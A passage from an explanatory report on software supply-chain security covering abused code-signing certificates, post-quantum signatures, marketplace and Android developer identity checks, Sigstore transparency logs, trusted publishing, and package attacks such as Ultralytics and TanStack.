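Fox Tempest got its certificates from Microsoft's Artifact Signing, a cloud service that checks a publisher's identity, holds the private key, and issues certificates that last only 72 hours. Microsoft thinks the group very likely passed the identity check with stolen American and Canadian identities. The group set up hundreds of accounts and created more than a thousand certificates. One customer used Fox Tempest's signing service to sign fake Microsoft Teams installers, bought advertisements shown to people searching for Teams, and in some cases installed ransomware.

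The certificates lasted 72 hours, less than a hundredth of the forum's limit, but the short lifetime made little difference. A short lifetime helps when a thief has stolen one key and can't get another. Fox Tempest controlled accounts that had passed the identity check, so it could request new certificates. Microsoft also had to revoke over a thousand of the certificates, because a timestamp can keep a signature valid long after the certificate expires.

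In May 2026 Microsoft also unsealed a lawsuit, seized the group's website and took hundreds of its virtual machines offline. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) adds that the company removed fraudulent accounts and strengthened its verification, but does not describe the new checks. Fox Tempest's customers complained that they had trouble reaching its service, but the group tried to move them to another company's signing service. Unless other signing services also tighten their checks, the trade can continue through them.

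An attacker obtained certificates from DigiCert, a large certificate authority, without stealing private keys or passing an identity check. On 2 April 2026 the attacker contacted DigiCert's support team by chat and sent a ZIP file that was supposed to contain a customer's screenshot. It contained a program that infected a support employee's computer. According to SANS, a security training organisation, the attacker then used the support portal to take the codes that customers use to collect certificates for approved orders. The attacker used these codes to collect certificates meant for genuine customers that DigiCert had already checked.

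DigiCert revoked certificates within 24 hours of discovering the problem and set the revocation date to the day of issue. This is the strictest option in the table above, and it was appropriate here because the attacker had held the certificates from the start. Risky Bulletin's *DigiCert hacked with a malicious screensaver file* reports that DigiCert cancelled all 60 orders it had processed while the attacker had access. DigiCert linked 27 of them to the attacker, including 11 it learned about because outsiders had found the certificates on malware. The customers behind the other 33 orders probably had to start again, though they had done nothing wrong. DigiCert's *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026) describes the number of certificates as limited and says there is no evidence of wider impact.

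### If an algorithm becomes forgeable

Revocation is designed for problems confined to particular keys. A weakness in the mathematics that let anyone compute a private key from the public one would be much harder to deal with. Old signatures would still verify, but so would forgeries, and the installer could not tell them apart.

A timestamp helps only if it relies on a different algorithm that is still sound. The installer could then accept signatures timestamped before the weakness became known and reject later ones. If the timestamp authority used the weak algorithm too, a forger could compute its private key from the public key and backdate a signature to any year. Removing the private key from the authority's hardware would not prevent this, because the forger would not need access to that copy.

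Publishers can protect old releases by getting a new timestamp under a stronger algorithm, provided they do so while the old algorithm is still secure. A registry that signs packages itself, such as npm, could instead re-sign its whole catalogue with a new key. Software signed only by its author is harder to re-sign, since the author may have gone out of business.

The trust anchors would also need replacing. They usually arrive in operating-system updates, which are themselves signed, so the update containing the new anchors has to go out while computers can still trust the old signature on it.

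A weak hash function causes a narrower problem by letting attackers forge certificates. The makers of Flame, spyware discovered in 2012, forged a certificate with the same digest as a legitimate one under the hash function MD5, so Microsoft's signature on the legitimate certificate was also valid for the forged one. Microsoft stopped accepting MD5 certificates in 2013. The CA/Browser Forum later retired the hash function SHA-1 for code-signing certificates in June 2021 and for timestamps in April 2022.

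The forum's existing rule would be hard to apply if a signature algorithm were broken. An authority must revoke a certificate within 24 hours of learning of a proven method for easily computing its private key. If the method worked on every key of a common type, authorities would have to revoke a large share of all code-signing certificates in a day. The exception for widespread harm would presumably apply.

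### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer would create this situation for RSA and for the elliptic-curve schemes ECDSA and Ed25519, which between them cover most code signing today. The US standards body NIST has standardised two replacements for signatures. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Both produce much larger signatures:

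| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 |
| ECDSA (P-256 curve) | 64 | 64 |
| ML-DSA-44, lowest security level | 1,312 | 2,420 |
| ML-DSA-87, highest level | 2,592 | 4,627 |
| SLH-DSA-128s, lowest level, small version | 32 | 7,856 |
| SLH-DSA-128f, lowest level, fast version | 32 | 17,088 |
| SLH-DSA-256s, highest level, small version | 64 | 29,792 |

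A certificate chain multiplies the size difference between ECDSA and ML-DSA, because a release usually comes with its own signature and two certificates, each containing a public key and a signature. These keys and signatures total 320 bytes with ECDSA and 19,065 bytes with ML-DSA-87. The larger total is negligible next to a 50-megabyte program, but it is about the size of the longest recommended SKILL.md for an agent skill. Even so, 19 kilobytes downloads quickly, and the signature need not take up any of the model's context window.

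There is now some doubt about ML-DSA, the smaller of the two replacements. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a new quantum method for attacking the kind of lattice problem behind it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) says that the method would need vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The method matters because the computation it needs grows more slowly as keys get larger, so larger keys add much less security against a quantum attacker than people had believed. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) also says that the results do not break lattice-based cryptography.

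The review group expects the attack to improve soon, but still recommends moving to the new standards because a quantum computer could break the current schemes with far fewer resources. It advises using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics, as Android 17 does with its paired signatures. SLH-DSA doesn't use lattices, so it's a reasonable choice for keys that must last for decades and sign rarely, such as an authority's root key, where its large signatures matter less.

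Researchers need time to test newer signature schemes for weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, found by researchers using an Anthropic model, that removed much of HAWK's security in July 2026. HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature scheme, was not in production use.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about mathematical flaws in certain cryptographic methods now used online. Each company had discovered such flaws independently, during tests of models it had not released. The flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice results. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods and have brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027.

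The statement doesn't name any algorithms, so only the few people who know the details can tell whether it concerns signatures. It gives marketplaces no reason to stop accepting RSA, ECDSA or Ed25519 signatures today, but anyone designing a signing format has good reason to record which algorithm made each signature and to make sure that installers can be updated to accept a new algorithm and refuse an old one.

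An executive order earlier in 2026 had already moved the deadline from 2035 to 2030 for US federal agencies to finish changing to quantum-resistant algorithms, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use these algorithms. The June 2026 version of the CA/Browser Forum's code-signing rules still covers only RSA, ECDSA and the older DSA for publishers' keys, so the forum will probably have to amend the rules before a publisher can get a publicly trusted certificate for an ML-DSA or SLH-DSA key.

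## How marketplaces check who a publisher is

Fox Tempest could sign malware because it had passed an identity check. Every certificate authority and marketplace has to decide how much evidence of identity to require, and any requirement also burdens honest publishers.

### Five kinds of check

DNS is the internet's directory of domain names, and only someone who manages a domain can add records to its entry. A D-U-N-S number is an identifier that the business-data firm Dun & Bradstreet gives to companies.

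| Check | What the publisher submits | What it shows | Cost to an honest publisher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Email address | A code or link sent to the address | The publisher can read mail there | Nothing |
| Source-hosting account | A login through a service such as GitHub | The publisher controls that account | Nothing |
| Domain | A code added to the domain's DNS records | The publisher manages that domain | Usually $10 to $20 a year |
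| Company registration | Registered name and number, often a D-U-N-S number | A company of that name exists | A registration fee and some paperwork |
| Government identity document | A photo of a passport or identity card, sometimes with a live picture of the holder | Somebody presented a document in that name | Little money, but a loss of privacy |

The checks are ordered roughly from the easiest to cheat to the hardest. Anyone can open any number of email accounts, so a working address does little more than let the marketplace send warnings. A publisher can also lose control of an address if its domain expires. In May 2022 an attacker bought the expired domain behind a Python developer's email address, recreated the address, used it to reset the developer's PyPI password, and published a malicious version of his package, ctx. PyPI now looks for expired domains, and by August 2025 it had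 withdrawn the verified status of more than 1,800 email addresses.

A new GitHub account is as easy to get as an email address. An account with years of real work behind it is harder to fake, but attackers can buy, steal or patiently build one. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan worked on XZ Utils, a compression tool found in most Linux systems, for about two years before adding a backdoor. A Microsoft engineer discovered the backdoor in March 2024, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was.

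A lapsed domain defeats a DNS check just as it defeats an email check, unless the marketplace repeats the check periodically. An attacker can also cheaply register a domain that resembles a well-known one and pass the check legitimately. The check therefore protects only users who see the domain and notice that it's the wrong one.

In many countries a person can register a company online in a few days, and even a shell company has a genuine registration number. A fraudster can also apply in the name of an existing company without its knowledge. To pass a check on individuals, a fraudster needs stolen documents, a person willing to lend their identity for money, or a good forgery. The news site 404 Media reported in 2024 that the service OnlyFake was selling images of fake identity documents for $15.

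The checks that are hardest to cheat aren't always the most useful to users. Someone looking for their bank's app learns more from proof that the publisher controls the bank's domain than from a check of an unknown employee's passport. The passport check is more useful to the police, because a domain's public record often hides its owner.

### Extended validation and Apple's developer programme

Before issuing an ordinary code-signing certificate to a company, a certificate authority checks that the company exists and that the applicant acts for it. For an extended-validation (EV) certificate, the authority also confirms the company's address, checks that it is in business, and contacts it using details found independently of the application. EV certificates usually cost several hundred dollars a year.

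For years SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns users about unfamiliar programs, immediately trusted new programs with an EV signature. This made EV certificates valuable to criminals too. In 2018 the security company Recorded Future found sellers asking $299 for an ordinary certificate and $1,599 for an EV certificate with a SmartScreen reputation. The certificates were issued in the names of real companies that probably didn't know. Microsoft ended this immediate trust in 2024, so programs with EV signatures now have to build a reputation like any others. EV certificates had already lost their other main advantage in 2023, when the rule on hardware keys began to apply to ordinary certificates.

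The higher price suggests that stricter checking made fraud harder. But fraud remained profitable because criminals were also willing to pay more for the automatic trust that came with an EV signature.

Apple charges developers $99 a year. Individuals enrol under their legal names and may have to show a government identity document. Organisations need a D-U-N-S number, a website and a representative authorised to sign contracts for them. Apple also reviews apps before they enter the App Store, and it scans Mac programs that developers distribute elsewhere for malware, a process called notarisation.

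Apple says it closed more than 146,000 developer accounts over fraud concerns in 2024 and rejected another 139,000 enrolments. The closed accounts had all passed enrolment, which includes a fee and an identity check, so Apple had to find much of the suspected fraud by other means.

### What a verified badge covers

Many marketplaces summarise their checks in a badge beside the publisher's name. The badges look alike, but the checks behind them differ considerably.

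GitHub Marketplace lists apps that connect to GitHub. To get its publisher badge, an organisation gives GitHub a contact email address, proves control of its domain, and requires its members to log in with two-factor authentication. The last requirement may help users most, because it makes the organisation's accounts harder to steal. The badge confirms only that the publisher meets these requirements. GitHub's *About marketplace badges* states that "GitHub does not analyze or inspect third party code." Some apps have a badge with a different tooltip, which means that they meet the rules for listing but GitHub has not verified their publisher. A user who doesn't hover over the badge could easily confuse the two.

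Docker Hub distributes container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. Docker (2026) says it gives publishers its Verified Publisher badge after a manual review confirms that they "are who they claim to be". Since August 2026, companies have been able to apply without going through Docker's sales team. The paid plan includes the badge, a higher position in search results and data on which companies download the publisher's software. A publisher without the badge may therefore just not have paid. Docker uses the same badge for images, AI models and agents, and advises users to also check digests, signatures and known vulnerabilities.

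The Snap Store, which distributes Linux applications, is more selective. According to Snapcraft's *Verified Accounts*, to be verified an organisation must normally have worked with the people who run the store, and at least two reviewers must approve it. It must also supply a group email address, so that the account doesn't depend on one employee. The store periodically reviews verified accounts to see whether their software is still maintained. It presents the badge, a green tick, as a sign of high quality as well as identity, although a genuine publisher can still release poor software.

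On the Visual Studio Code Marketplace, which distributes extensions for Microsoft's code editor, a publisher earns a blue tick by proving control of a domain. The publisher must also have had an extension listed for at least six months, and the domain must be at least six months old. The waiting period slows down anyone who wants a new tick after each ban. The check does not establish which person or company controls the domain.

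In 2025 researchers at the software security company OX Security showed that a malicious extension could appear as "verified" in several code editors, including Visual Studio Code and Cursor. They copied the values that the editor used to recognise a verified extension into their own extension, and the editor displayed the mark while running their code. The trick worked for extensions installed from a file, such as one downloaded from GitHub. Microsoft replied that the behaviour was by design, and that its signature checks would keep such an extension out of its marketplace.

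That reply covers people who install only from the marketplace. People who also install from elsewhere could see a trusted publisher's mark on someone else's code, even though the check of the publisher's domain was sound. An editor should show a mark only after checking a signature that covers the files it is about to run.

### Android developer verification

Android's signing rules don't require a verified name. Google Play has required developers to verify their identities since 2023, but according to SC Media, developers who distributed their apps elsewhere did not have to. On 25 August 2025, Google announced that it would extend the requirement to these developers. Frey (2025) wrote in *A new layer of security for certified Android devices* that malicious developers were hiding behind anonymity and returning with another harmful app after Google removed the previous one.

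The rule applies to certified devices, meaning those that come with Google's services. F-Droid, an app store for open-source software, estimates that these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China (The Hacker News, *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries*, 2026).

A developer who distributes apps only outside Google Play registers in these steps, which Google sets out in *Elevating Android security to keep it open and safe* and in Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*:

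1. The developer provides a legal name, postal address, email address and phone number. An organisation adds a D-U-N-S number and verifies its website. Google may also ask for a government identity document.
2. The developer enters the app's package name and the digest of its signing certificate.
3. If the package name is already in use, the developer signs a copy of the app with the private key and uploads it. This proves control of the key without handing it over.

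Full accounts also require a $25 registration fee. Students and hobbyists can get a free account with just an email address, but can share their apps with only a limited number of devices. Google first set the limit at 20 and later raised it to 50, according to *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026).

When a user installs an app, a Google service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered it. This check covers first installations, which Android's same-key rule for updates doesn't. A verified developer could still register a counterfeit banking app under a new package name, because Google doesn't examine the app's content as part of this process.

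### The first months of enforcement

Google originally planned to require a verified developer for every app installed on a certified device in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore or Thailand from September 2026. Android Authority reported that Google chose those countries because fraudulent apps, often from repeat offenders, were a particular problem there. Registration opened to all developers in March 2026.

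In June Google narrowed the first phase to installations from seven stores: Google Play and those of Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Enforcement began on 30 September for devices running Android 7 or later. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, warned that Google would also remove unregistered apps from Google Play worldwide after that date. Google had registered 99% of Play apps automatically.

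The worldwide rollout starts in January 2027 with the same seven distributors. Over the following months, Google plans to extend it to every other source, including open-source stores and files downloaded from websites (known as sideloading when used to install apps).

Users will still be able to install unregistered apps, but Google has made this deliberately slow. Simons (2026), in *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, lists the steps:

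1. Turn on a setting in the phone's developer options.
2. Unlock the phone again and confirm that nobody is applying pressure to make the change.
3. Restart the phone.
4. Wait 24 hours.
5. Return to the setting and allow unregistered apps, either for seven days or indefinitely.

The procedure is meant to stop scammers who talk a victim through an installation over the phone. The restart ends the call, and the day's wait gives the victim time to think or ask someone. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that people who install apps from a computer with Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool, don't have to wait.

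By November, developers had registered millions of apps, which Google says account for more than 99% of Android installations worldwide, so most people will probably notice no difference. The figure is a poor guide to safety because a new scam app may have only a few hundred victims, and thousands of such apps could fit into the remaining 1%. That 1% would also include legitimate apps whose developers can't or won't register.

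### Testing Google's evidence

Google's main evidence is that it finds much more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than on Google Play. Frey put the difference at over 50 times in August 2025, and Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) put it at over 90 times in March 2026. Neither announcement explains how Google counted, so it's unclear whether the ratio compares apps, installations or devices, or why it nearly doubled in seven months.

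Sideloading is probably much riskier than using Google Play, whatever the exact figure. But the comparison is weak evidence about identity checks, because Google Play differs from the open web in many other ways, such as scanning and reviewing apps. Suppose that 1,000 out of every 100,000 apps are malicious when developers release them, both on Play and elsewhere. If Play's scanners caught 980 of them, 20 would remain, and sideloaded apps would be about 50 times as likely to be malicious, even though identity checks had contributed nothing to the difference.

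The 50-fold figure doesn't show that the change will help, although it may. Android Authority, commenting on the figure, wrote that it was hard to argue the change wouldn't do some good. A better test would compare Google Play before and after it introduced identity checks in 2023. Frey says that Google has "seen firsthand" how the checks help to stop malware and fraud on Play, but gives no numbers.

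Google Play also still has many bad apps. McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) reports more than 1,900 adware apps linked to a single campaign. *Google Play Early Access Abused by Thousands of Suspicious Android Apps* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an investigation by the security company Bitdefender into apps that used fake rewards, deepfake advertisements and the names of well-known brands. Both companies sell protection against such apps, and adware is usually less harmful than software that steals from bank accounts. Their findings show that a determined group can get a large number of unwanted apps into a store that requires verification, though they don't measure how many more bad apps there would have been without identity checks.

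The new programme has not yet produced any direct evidence. It has been running for about two months and covers only apps installed from stores, while Google's argument for it is based on apps that come from elsewhere.

### The objections

Keep Android Open, a campaign against the programme, objects to the fee, the identity documents and the need to accept Google's terms. The campaign claims on its website that developers will no longer be able to create Android apps without registering with Google. This is an overstatement, given the free accounts, the 24-hour procedure and Android Debug Bridge.

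The objection about anonymity is harder to answer. Some developers, such as those whose apps help people get around censorship, have good reasons to hide their names. A hobbyist account requires no identity document, but its limit of 50 devices makes it of little use to someone trying to reach the public. The developer could release the app unregistered, but every user would then have to go through the 24-hour procedure. Pogorelec quotes a reply from Matthew Forsythe, Google's director for Android app safety, that experienced users can choose to accept the risk while others keep their protection against scams. But many people who need the censorship app probably aren't experienced users.

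F-Droid reviews the source code of open-source apps and builds many of the apps itself, much as Debian does. Google's rule requires someone to register each package name and its signing key. F-Droid says it cannot require volunteer developers to register with Google. It also refuses to register the names itself, because that would effectively take exclusive distribution rights away from the developers. In September 2025 it warned that the rule would end the project.

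F-Droid also argues that a developer's real identity is irrelevant if users can be confident that an app was built from the published source code, as heise's *F-Droid* explains. This is a good argument about altered builds, because F-Droid's procedure gives users evidence about the code that an identity check can't. The argument is weaker when the source code itself is malicious, because reviewers can miss a well-hidden backdoor, and if one is found later, knowing who put it there would help.

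Google has since published a guide to registering apps from open-source stores, but the requirement remains. By July 2026, F-Droid was calling Google's checking service a virus, in a post quoted in *Android is almost dead* (Holwerda, 2026). F-Droid complained that the service has full privileges on the phone and that users can't remove it. "Virus" is rhetoric, but Google does install the service automatically on most Android devices.

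Google's March announcement says that registration is required for updates as well as installations. Holwerda, who uses a web browser from F-Droid, fears that it will one day stop working, but it is more likely to stop receiving updates. A user who hadn't completed the 24-hour procedure could be left with an old browser and its known security flaws.

The broadest objection is to the control the rule would give Google. Ticong (2025), in *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google’s New Decree*, reports F-Droid's warning that the rule would create a "choke point". Frey replies that verification is like an identity check at an airport, which is separate from bag screening. Google will confirm who developers are without reviewing their apps, and developers can still use any store. But to stop repeat offenders, Google must be able to withdraw a developer's registration. One company could then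 remove a developer from the normal installation route on nearly all Android phones outside China, so critics can reasonably ask who would hear an appeal.

Opinion divides roughly between those who deal with the effects of fraud and those whom the restrictions inconvenience. The Brazilian banking federation and government ministries in Indonesia and Thailand, which deal with the victims of fraud, welcomed the plan. In an Android Authority poll, 82% of respondents said the 24-hour procedure was overkill or made Android less open. The respondents were readers of a website for Android enthusiasts, so they don't represent phone users in general.

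### Accountability and prevention

An identity check might prevent a malicious release, because the publisher can't pass it or is afraid of being caught. It might also limit the harm after a release, by letting the marketplace ban the person rather than just the app and perhaps give the police a name.

The second benefit depends on what a new identity costs. For example, a scammer might earn $2,000 from each malicious app before Google removes it. If Google removes only the app, the scammer can publish another at almost no cost. If Google also bans the developer, the scammer has to get a new identity for, say, $300, and still makes $1,700 on the next app. A scammer who earns only $200 per app would have to give up. Real costs vary, but Fox Tempest's customers paid at least $5,000 to have malware signed, so some criminals can afford a new identity. A ban does more damage if it also removes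 every other app registered under the same identity, because the scammer can't spread the cost over many apps.

Legal accountability is less certain. If the documents were stolen, the name on file belongs to another victim. Even a correct name may be of little use if the offender lives in a country that won't prosecute.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of Google's case, that identity checks probably slow down repeat offenders and drive out some of the less profitable scams. They do not reliably prevent a first malicious release, as the adware on Google Play and the fraudulently obtained signing certificates show. Google could strengthen its case by publishing how often banned developers return, and how that changed after 2023. The gradual rollout would also allow a comparison between countries where the rule covers sideloaded apps and countries where it doesn't yet, if Google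 published malware figures for each.

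## Short-lived keys, public logs and build provenance

An identity check can't help if someone later steals the publisher's private key. Certificate authorities require publishers to keep keys in hardware devices, which volunteers who maintain free software rarely own. With Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, a publisher makes a new key for every signature and discards it minutes later.

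### Signing with an existing account

Sigstore has two central services. Fulcio is a certificate authority, and Rekor is a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but that nobody can silently change. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of people who sign software, sets out the workflow. When Example Tools signs version 1.2 of its converter, it takes these steps:

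1. A programmer logs in through an identity provider such as GitHub or Google. The provider returns a signed token stating which account logged in.
2. A signing program on the programmer's computer makes a new key pair.
3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, which checks the token and issues a certificate linking the key to the account. The certificate is valid for about ten minutes.
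4. The program signs the release with the private key.
5. It sends the signature and the certificate to Rekor, which adds them to the log.
6. It deletes the private key.

An automated job can do the same without a person, because GitHub also issues tokens to jobs that run on its servers.

The certificate has almost certainly expired by the time a user installs the converter, so the user's computer relies on the Rekor entry or a trusted timestamp as evidence that the signature existed before the certificate expired.

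Short-lived keys limit the use of a stolen private key to at most ten minutes, but they don't stop a thief who can log in to the account from getting a certificate for a new key. Fox Tempest could do the same when its 72-hour certificates expired.

In November 2026 the security company Chainguard found a way to make a ten-minute certificate last forever. The flaw, which Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes, involved Ed25519, one of the signature schemes that Sigstore accepts. An Ed25519 signature consists of a point R on a curve and a number S. It is valid if

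S × B = R + k × A

where B is a fixed point, A is the public key, and k is a number computed from R, A and the message. One point on the curve behaves like zero under addition. If A is that point, k × A is zero whatever k is, so the message no longer affects the result, and one fixed signature is valid for every possible file.

Sigstore accepted the zero point as a public key. An attacker with one stolen login token could get a certificate for that key, then get the fixed signature timestamped within the ten minutes. Since the timestamp covers only the signature, the attacker could reuse the signature and timestamp on new malware years later. Chainguard reported the flaw on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes the same day. Neither accepting the zero point nor timestamping only the signature was dangerous alone, which helps explain why earlier testing missed the problem.

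### Proving that an entry is in the log

Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, so a user can confirm that a signature is in the log with only a few digests. Downloading the whole log to check would be far too slow.

Suppose a log has eight entries, e1 to e8. The log computes a digest of each entry, so h1 = H(e1), h2 = H(e2) and so on. It then joins neighbouring digests and hashes each pair: h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2), where ‖ means writing one after the other. Repeating this gives h1234 and h5678, and one more round gives a single digest for the entire log, called the root, which the log signs.

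If Example Tools' signature is entry e3, the log can prove this by sending three digests: h4, h12 and h5678. The checking program computes the others:

1. h3 = H(e3)
2. h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
3. h1234 = H(h12 ‖ h34)
4. root = H(h1234 ‖ h5678)

If the result equals the signed root, e3 is in the log. To fake a proof for a missing entry, an attacker would have to find digests that hash to the same root, which is infeasible with a secure hash function.

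Each extra digest doubles the number of entries a proof can cover, so ten digests are enough for 1,024 entries and 20 for 1,048,576. SHA-256 digests are 32 bytes each, so a proof for a log of a million entries takes 640 bytes. Rekor is much larger. *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (Proulx, 2026) links to an entry from June 2026 that is number 1,691,052,570. A single tree of that size would need 31 digests, or 992 bytes.

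A user can also use the tree to check whether anyone has rewritten the log. Suppose the user saved the root, h1234, when the log had four entries. Once the log has eight, it can send h5678, and the user checks that H(h1234 ‖ h5678) equals the new root. If someone had altered or deleted one of the first four entries, the two values would differ.

A dishonest operator could still show victims one version of the log and everybody else another, and each version would pass these checks. People can discover this only by comparing the roots they have seen, so some log operators have independent organisations collect and countersign the roots.

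### Who watches, and what they can see

Suppose a thief logs in as Example Tools and signs malware. Fulcio issues a genuine certificate, and Rekor records the signature in its public log under Example Tools' name. The entry is evidence of the theft, but a stranger reading it has no reason to think it is false. Example Tools would recognise it if somebody there ran a program that searched the log for the company's name and compared each entry with its real releases. Otherwise, the entry may help investigators afterwards but won't prevent the attack.

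The log also publishes the signer's identity. For an automated job, this is the name of a repository and a workflow, which is usually public already. For a person who signs by hand, it may be an email address, which nobody can later remove without breaking the log. The developer of an app for getting around censorship could use a pseudonymous account, because Fulcio doesn't ask for a legal name, but anyone could link the releases signed with that account. Companies have similar concerns about private projects. According to Nesbitt, GitHub signs attestations for private repositories through its own copy of Sigstore, which has no transparency log.

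The Go programming language instead uses a log to make it hard to give one victim an altered copy of a package version that everyone else receives intact. Since 2019, its checksum database has recorded the digest of each package version it has processed, and the standard Go tools consult it. The database doesn't identify anyone, so malicious versions are logged in the same way as others.

### Trusted publishing

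The upload tokens that registries accept are long-lived secrets too. In September 2025 a self-replicating worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by stealing these tokens and publishing infected versions of the victims' packages. It infected more than 500 versions across 195 packages, according to SecurityWeek's *GitHub Boosting Security in Response to NPM Supply Chain Attacks*.

Trusted publishing replaces the stored token with a temporary one. It depends on workflows, which are files in a repository that tell a service such as GitHub Actions what to run, and when. Example Tools might have a workflow that builds and uploads the converter whenever a programmer marks a new version. The process has two parts, starting with a setup that the maintainer does once:

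1. In the package's settings on npm, the maintainer enters the GitHub account, the repository and the filename of the workflow. According to npm, the maintainer can also name an environment, a GitHub feature that can restrict which branches of the source code may publish.
2. When the workflow runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow.
3. The workflow sends this token to npm, which compares it with the settings.
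4. If they match, npm returns a credential that can publish the package and expires within minutes.

A thief who searches a developer's laptop the next day won't find a working npm token if the developer has also revoked the old ones.

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in April 2023, and npm made it generally available in July 2025. Hex, the registry for Elixir and Erlang, followed in October 2026 with credentials that last 15 minutes and can publish only one package.

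### What a provenance attestation records

Trusted publishing controls who may upload a release. A provenance attestation gives users a signed record of where the release came from. On npm, a package published this way from GitHub or GitLab gets one automatically, unless the publisher opts out, as GitHub (2025) announced. For version 1.2 of the converter, it might contain:

| Field | Value |
| --- | --- |
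| Package | Name, version and digest of the file |
| Repository | example/converter on GitHub |
| Commit | The identifier of one exact state of the source code |
| Branch or tag | The tag v1.2 |
| Workflow | release.yml |
| Builder | A machine hosted by GitHub |
| Run | A link to the log of this build |

The commit is the most useful addition to an ordinary signature, because a reviewer can read that exact source code, or rebuild it and compare the result. In *Securing Packages in npm, Homebrew, PyPI, Maven Central, and RubyGems*, Steindler also emphasises the links to source code, build instructions and logs.

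Programmers sometimes object that their tools already record the digest of each package they install. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, answers that a recorded digest shows whether the bytes have changed but "can't tell you whether they were ever the right bytes". An attestation doesn't prove that they were right either, but it can help an investigator find out.

A publish attestation records who uploaded a file, or which files a version should contain, but not how the files were built. For each version with provenance, npm also stores a publish attestation. PyPI's usual upload tool produces only a publish attestation. Nesbitt looked up the attestation for a recent version of pip, Python's package installer, and found a single statement, which listed GitHub as the publisher.

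The difference matters if Example Tools builds its Python package on a programmer's laptop, stores the finished file in the repository, and has a workflow upload it. A publish attestation would correctly show that the workflow uploaded the file, and its Sigstore certificate would name the repository. But neither would show that the file was built from the repository's source code, and malware on the laptop could have changed it.

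### Trusting the workflow

A user who checks an author's signature relies on the author to protect a key and to sign only sound releases. Checking provenance instead means relying on the build workflow and everyone who can influence it, including people who can edit the repository, the company that runs the build machines, and the developers of any tools the workflow downloads. If an attacker gets malicious code into the workflow, the build service will still accurately record that the release came from the expected repository.

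SLSA, the framework for securing software releases, sets three build levels, which differ in how much they limit this influence:

| Level | Requirement |
| --- | --- |
| Build L1 | The publisher provides provenance, which need not be signed. |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service produces and signs the provenance. |
| Build L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing credentials out of their reach. |

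According to SLSA (2026), users at level 2 trust each developer who can influence the workflow, whereas at level 3 they trust the build service. npm's built-in provenance meets level 2. A project on GitHub can reach level 3 by building with a shared workflow that its own developers can't edit, but users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

Even at level 3, a backdoor that Example Tools' own programmer put in the source code would get perfect provenance.

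### Ultralytics

In two waves in December 2024, an attacker published four malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular Python package for recognising objects in images. The project used trusted publishing.

The attacker first got malicious code into the cache of the project's GitHub workflow. A cache stores files from one run so that later runs can reuse them. The release workflow added the cached code to the package, which then went to PyPI through the usual route with valid attestations.

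In the second wave, the attacker uploaded versions directly, using a PyPI token that the workflow could still read. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) suggests that the token may have been left over from before the project adopted trusted publishing. These versions had no attestations, and nothing in the source repository corresponded to them.

Investigators could tell from the attestations and the public log that the first versions had come through the workflow, so the malicious code was either in the repository or had entered during the build. They didn't have to consider a stolen token for that wave. The second wave had no attestations, which distinguished it from the first.

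A user who required a valid attestation would have rejected the second wave but not the first. PyPI expected attacks like the second to become less effective once installers recorded a package's expected provenance and noticed when it was missing.

### TanStack and the poisoned cache

Attackers used a poisoned cache again 17 months later, in a larger attack on npm. On 11 May 2026 they published 84 malicious versions across 42 packages from TanStack, a group of tools for building websites. SLSA describes three steps:

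1. TanStack had a workflow that checked the size of proposed changes. It ran code from strangers' proposals with some of the repository's own privileges, so the attackers proposed a change containing malicious code.
2. The code altered the cache that the release workflow would later use.
3. When the release workflow ran, the malicious code searched the machine's memory, found the token that identified the workflow, and used it to publish to npm.

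The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch, because the build had run there. A worm in the packages, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, then spread to more than 170 packages, including some belonging to the AI company Mistral.

Several reports said that the malicious packages had valid level 3 attestations. The SLSA project replies that the signatures were valid but the build service didn't meet level 3, which requires that no build be able to poison another's cache or reach the signing credentials. The project says a service that met these requirements would have prevented this attack. That argument is sound for the way these attackers got in, though the project has an interest in defending its framework. The project concedes that the framework doesn't cover the unsafe trigger in the first step.

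The attestations contained nothing suspicious, but the build logs showed that both runs that published malware had failed. A test detected a problem after the stolen token had already been used to publish the packages. According to SLSA, an alert for packages published during failed runs could have shortened the attack by hours.

In June 2026 GitHub stopped less trusted workflows from changing the cache they share with other workflows. This closes the route from the first step to the third, but some other ways of getting code into a release workflow remain.

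### Red Hat and the one-second branch

On 1 June 2026, an attacker put a worm that steals credentials into more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages, without using a poisoned cache. Proulx, who investigated the attack for Boost Security, thinks the attacker had probably stolen a maintainer's GitHub credentials from an infected computer, though that was unconfirmed when he wrote.

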